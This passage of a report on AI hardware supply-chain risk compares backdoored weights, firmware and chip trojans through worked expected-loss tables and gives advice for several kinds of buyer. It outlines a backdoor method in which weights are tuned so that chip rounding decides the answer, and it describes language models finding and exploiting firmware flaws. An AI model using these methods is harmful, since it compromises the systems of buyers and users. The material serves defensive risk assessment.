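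#### When the weights cause the mismatch

When a model gives different answers on two chips, the cause may be the model's weights rather than a malicious chip. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how an attacker can alter a model so that its answer to a chosen input depends on the type of chip. The attacker adjusts the weights until the model is almost undecided about that input, then amplifies the rounding differences between the chips so that they determine the answer. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without making the model worse at its normal work. Both chips are sound, so a buyer who blamed the mismatch on the hardware could return a good chip and keep using the altered weights.

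#### Exact comparison

A checker that imitates a chip's rounding in software doesn't need a tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) emulates language models running on several types of NVIDIA GPU and matches their output bit for bit. The checker needs to know details such as which software ran and how the server grouped the requests, and that software must avoid operations whose order varies from run to run.

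Cankaya designed this to catch operators who lie about what they are running, but it should also catch a chip that miscalculates. One wrong bit would be enough to start an investigation. Emulation is much slower than the GPU, so an operator could check only a sample of its work. The check could also miss a permanent alteration shared by every chip of that type, because researchers work out a GPU's rounding rules by studying real GPUs and might copy the alteration into the emulator as normal behaviour.

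#### Catching a rare trigger

Test prompts chosen by the buyer will almost never contain the attacker's trigger. Real requests are more promising, because the attacker has to send the trigger in order to use the trojan. If an operator rechecks a random fraction r of all requests, and the attacker uses the trigger k times, the chance of rechecking at least one triggered request is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

Rechecking 1% of requests gives a 63% chance of catching an attacker who uses the trigger 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one who uses it once. Rechecking every request would catch the single use too, but it would roughly double the computing bill. That expense might be reasonable for a system that approves large bank transfers but too much for a chatbot.

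Recomputing an answer on another maker's chip detects only hardware faults that make the two answers differ. It doesn't reveal a circuit that leaks data or an off switch that nobody has used yet. It may also miss a trojan in an IP core that both makers bought from the same supplier. Nor does it detect an ordinary backdoor in the weights, which gives the same bad answer on every chip.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

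A buyer's yearly risk from one kind of attack is

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × P(unnoticed if successful) × loss.

"Unnoticed" means the buyer doesn't discover the attack in time to prevent the harm. The table applies this to three buyers. **All the numbers are invented for illustration.** Nobody has measured most of them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

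| Buyer and kind of attack | Attempt in a year | Success | Unnoticed | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: downloaded weights | 10% | 20% | 50% | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Firm: firmware and boards | 5% | 10% | 60% | $5 million | $15,000 |
| Firm: altered chip | 0.01% | 10% | 90% | $5 million | $45 |
| Laboratory: poisoned training data | 50% | 2% | 50% | $1 billion | $5 million |
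| Laboratory: firmware and boards | 30% | 5% | 50% | $1 billion | $7.5 million |
| Laboratory: altered chip | 0.5% | 20% | 90% | $1 billion | $900,000 |
| State: weights | 20% | 10% | 50% | $100 million | $1 million |
| State: off switch in a rival's chips | 2% | 50% | 90% | $5 billion | $45 million |

For the firm, weights are about 1,100 times as risky as an altered chip but only about three times as risky as firmware and boards, so how much lower the hardware risk is depends heavily on whether "hardware" includes firmware and boards.

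The chance of an attempt on the chip is the least certain number in the table. Suppose the firm thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely. The average is then about 0.5%, and the expected loss from the chip rises about fiftyfold, from $45 to about $2,300. The expected loss from weights is still much larger, so the firm can be very wrong about how often anyone tampers with chips without changing its priorities.

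For the state, the ranking is reversed, mostly because the loss is so large. If the other numbers stay the same, the off switch remains the bigger risk unless the chance of an attempt is below about 1 in 2,250 a year, and few governments could be that confident that a rival wouldn't try.

The formula omits the cost of fixing the problem, so it makes hardware look less risky than it is. A buyer who discovers a bad model in time can delete it, but one who discovers a bad circuit still has to replace the accelerators. The formula also treats each buyer separately. If a foundry altered a set of masks, 1,000 firms could each lose $5 million in the same week. Each firm's average loss would be no higher than if the losses were unrelated, but together the firms would lose $5 billion and then compete for the same replacement chips. Regulators and insurers should care about this combined loss even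 if no single firm has much reason to.

### Whether AI makes firmware attacks cheaper

Language models have become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which includes firmware. Vendors often publish firmware updates on their websites, so an attacker can download the code, have a model search it for flaws, and test an attack on a second-hand server. A model can also compare an update with the previous version to work out which flaw the vendor fixed, and the attacker can then exploit that flaw on machines whose owners haven't installed the update.

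According to a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, AI is likely to strengthen attackers who have few resources. This matters for firmware because the skill needed to attack it has been one of the main barriers. If the chance of an attempt on the firm's firmware rose from 5% to 20%, the expected loss would rise from $15,000 to $60,000 and exceed the expected loss from weights. Defenders can use the same AI models, and a vendor has the advantage of the original source code. If better code halved the chance of success, the expected loss would fall to $30,000. However, finding a flaw helps the defender only once owners install the fix, and many are slow to update their BMCs.

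AI helps attackers much less with silicon than with firmware. It can write a trojan and might help a foundry's engineers interpret a layout, but someone still has to get the altered design into the masks. AI can't forge a vendor's signature, so an attacker would have to use it to find a mistake in the code that checks the signature or to help steal the key. AI will probably make firmware even easier to attack relative to transistors, which is another reason to assess them separately.

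### Four kinds of buyer

An organisation's exposure depends on whether it trains its own models, hosts models that others have trained, or pays for a service, according to the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *AI Supply Chain* project page. Many organisations don't know enough about their suppliers to judge their exposure. In the centre's 2026 paper, 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, though only 18 people completed the survey.

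#### A firm that downloads weights

The common judgment that hardware is the lower risk fits this buyer best. The buyer is an unlikely target for a state and has the same accelerators as everyone else, but it may choose among thousands of models from people it has never heard of.

The firm can also reduce its largest risk cheaply. Suppose it takes models only from their original developers, refuses file formats that can run code, and checks signatures. If this cuts the chance of a successful attack through weights from 20% to 4%, the expected loss from such attacks falls to $10,000, less than the $15,000 from firmware and boards. The firm should then work on securing its management controllers and their updates. It would need to reduce these risks much further before spending money on chip trojans made sense.

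#### A laboratory that trains its own models

A laboratory that trains from scratch avoids backdoors in other people's pre-trained weights, but it still collects training data from strangers. It is also one of the few private organisations that a state might attack through hardware. The state's more obvious motive would be to steal a valuable model rather than corrupt it. In the table, poisoned data is less than six times as risky as an altered chip, and firmware is riskier than both.

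Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would confirm that the chip keeps the host out of its memory, produces valid attestation reports and rejects unsigned firmware. They are a sensible check that the security features work, but a chip with a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger would pass them all. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest the Trusted Foundry programme for some components, but it is closed to private companies without government contracts.

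Their proposal to limit outgoing data is more useful against a chip that nobody can fully inspect. The laboratory would keep its weights in an isolated area whose outgoing connection has a physical speed limit. If the model took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabit per second, copying it out would take about six months, even if the thief used the whole connection. The limit slows theft whether or not the accelerators are compromised, provided that the device enforcing it can be trusted, but it doesn't prevent sabotage.

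Some protections have to come from the chip's designer. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to help isolate its memory, and they want accelerators that can do this alone. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now.

#### A cloud customer

A company that rents GPUs and loads a downloaded model onto them faces the same risk from the weights as the first firm, but its hardware risk depends on the provider. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the provider usually looks after the physical machines and the customer configures the software it runs on them.

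If a careful provider reduced the chance of a successful firmware attack to 2%, the expected loss in the table would be $3,000, far below the risk from weights. With a careless provider and a 40% chance, it would be $60,000, and hardware would be the larger risk. Customers can rarely tell how careful a provider is, but they can ask for audit reports and attestation, and avoid unfamiliar companies whose only attraction is a low price.

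Cloud customers can rent another maker's accelerators for a few hours and rerun a sample of their work on them, which would be expensive for a company that owns its machines.

Customers who only pay for answers from a hosted model can't inspect its weights or hardware. Ranking hardware as the lower risk has little practical use for them, because the same provider controls both and their protection is mostly a contract and the option to switch providers.

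#### A state that buys from a rival

Most of the reasons for trusting hardware fail when a rival government has power over the chip's designer. The designer is then accountable to that government, and its engineers can insert a backdoor cheaply. Comparing the silicon with the layout won't expose the backdoor, because it is in both.

Fear of exposure is still some deterrent, since a vendor caught hiding an off switch could lose most of its foreign customers. The rival could also more easily ban further sales and software support, but that would do damage slowly, and the accelerators already installed would keep running. A hidden off switch could stop them in the first hour of a crisis. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that as AI becomes part of defence support and critical infrastructure, compromising its supply chain becomes a plausible way to cause widespread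 disruption.

The state can keep the machines off the internet, which makes it harder to send them a command but doesn't stop a timer. It can buy from suppliers in more than one country, or use the rival's chips only for work it could do without. It could also pay extra for accelerators from a maker it trusts, if one exists. Using the table's numbers, eliminating the off switch would be worth $45 million a year, or $225 million over five years. If the state were buying 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, that would justify a 7.5% premium. A government that cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about its average loss would pay more, and some already accept slower domestic chips.
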